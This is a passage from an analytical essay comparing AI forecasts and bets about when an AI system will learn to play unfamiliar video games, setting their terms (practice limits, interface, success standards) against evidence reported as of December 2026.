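The question requires a direct demonstration, so the estimate moves later with every month that passes without one. Companies have little commercial reason to run an old Atari game under these exact conditions. AI models improved a good deal during 2025, so the later dates probably don't mean that forecasters thought the technology was getting worse.

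Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed, with only the Atari game left. He credited the passes to three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the question requires a single system. Newer models can very likely pass all three, so this is more a fault in the tally than a real obstacle.

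In November 2025, 62 people on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) expected an AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes by April 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast for the weak-AI question, which allows 200 times as much practice but had a date a year and a half later. The weak-AI question also requires a unified system, which may explain some of the difference, and the small number of forecasters on the Montezuma question may explain the rest.

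The same page listed May 2029 as the estimate for an AI winning Portal 2 on its first run. It listed July 2036 for an AI finishing The Talos Principle, another puzzle game, without being told the goal, but only seven people had made that forecast, too few to take the date seriously. GPT-6 Astra has since finished the original Portal with pauses, so 2029 looks late for Portal 2 if pausing is allowed.

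### How the terms differ

| | Researcher surveys | Marcus–Brundage bet | Metaculus question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of game | Random, including difficult games | Almost any new game | Montezuma's Revenge |
| Practice allowed | Under 10 minutes of game time, plus training on other games | A few minutes or hours | Under 100 hours |
| Standard of success | About as good as a human novice | Master the basics and solve original puzzles | Explore all 24 rooms |
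| Interface | Not specified | Not specified | Picture and standard controls |
| Other tasks for the same system | None | At least seven of the other nine tasks may count towards a win, and some tailoring is allowed | Three language and mathematics tests |
| Robot | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Only the Metaculus question comes close to controller-only play, but it is also the only one that uses a fixed, famous game, Montezuma's Revenge. People have published maps of the game for decades, so a general-purpose model could know the rooms before it starts. A pass would show that one system can do several different things, including play from the screen, but not that it can learn an unseen game.

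The surveys and the bet, by contrast, require new or random games but don't specify the interface, so an agent that reads the game's internal state could arguably pass. Under the terms of the Marcus–Brundage bet, a judge could either require the agent to play from the screen or accept a program interface.

None of the three clearly rules out pausing the game while the model computes, so a model could arguably spend a minute on every jump. The surveys limit "game time", which doesn't pass while the game is stopped. The Metaculus limit is the equivalent of 100 hours of play, which restricts how much experience the system gets, not how fast it computes.

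The novice standard in the surveys is also less demanding than it sounds, because most beginners are still confused by the menus after ten minutes with a complicated strategy game. Difficult games are harder for the machine, but they also lower the human score. The standard may be hardest for a machine to meet in simple games that people learn at once, such as one where the player drops a moving block at the right moment.

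None of the forecasts or bets requires a machine to move a real controller. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that their bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware or robotics. Forecasts that do require a robot involve other tasks. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) discuss an earlier list by Marcus that includes cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen but no video game. According to Longterm Wiki, Metaculus's stricter question on general AI requires assembling a model car and also includes no game. The researcher surveys have separate tasks for folding laundry and building Lego sets. Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast for a robot that learns a new game with a controller.

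### The terms against the evidence of December 2026

**The surveys' random game.** Current models meet the learning condition in one kind of game, the turn-based puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. The best models have nearly perfect scores on these games, which usually take a person less than ten minutes per attempt. But the puzzles are far from a random sample of computer games.

AI GameStore, with its remakes of popular games, is a closer match, but nobody has published results on it for current models. Lumine 2 has made hours of progress in games it wasn't trained on, but its developers didn't compare it with beginners. The missing experiment is fairly simple and would involve drawing games at random from a large shop, giving current models and beginners ten minutes with each, and comparing how well they play.

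The researchers' date of late 2028 doesn't look too early, since "feasible" includes whatever a leading laboratory could build within a year. If paused play counts, machines could well reach the milestone sooner. It is much more doubtful that they will be able to play fast 3D games in real time by then.

The bet's task involves a new game and original puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 scores also support the puzzle half, but they don't establish that a machine can play "almost any" game. Finishing Portal doesn't count as solving original puzzles, because the solutions have been public since 2007. Nobody has tested a model on new, private levels.

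There is also some evidence against a pass. Lumine 2 still has trouble with memory and with learning during play, and Claude Fable 5 kept getting lost in its single run through an unfamiliar version of Pokémon. Judges could reasonably say in December 2026 that AI hasn't met this condition yet, but more than a year remains. Cost is unlikely to prevent a pass, because the Portal run would have cost $571 at list prices and the terms suggest a limit of about $1 million per task.

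**The Metaculus question's 24 rooms.** General-purpose models can already explain their answers and describe what is on a screen, so they probably meet the condition of being unified. But none has publicly completed a run through all 24 rooms within the practice limit of 100 hours, which is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames per second. The Atari agent MEME used 200 million frames per game in its published results, more than nine times the limit, and it can't take an exam or hold a conversation.

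A general-purpose model with notes, playing a game that pauses while it thinks, might need only a few hours of game time. No one appears to have published such a run, so this condition is untested rather than failed. It is probably the easiest of the three to settle, because anyone with an Atari emulator and a few hundred dollars for model calls could try it.
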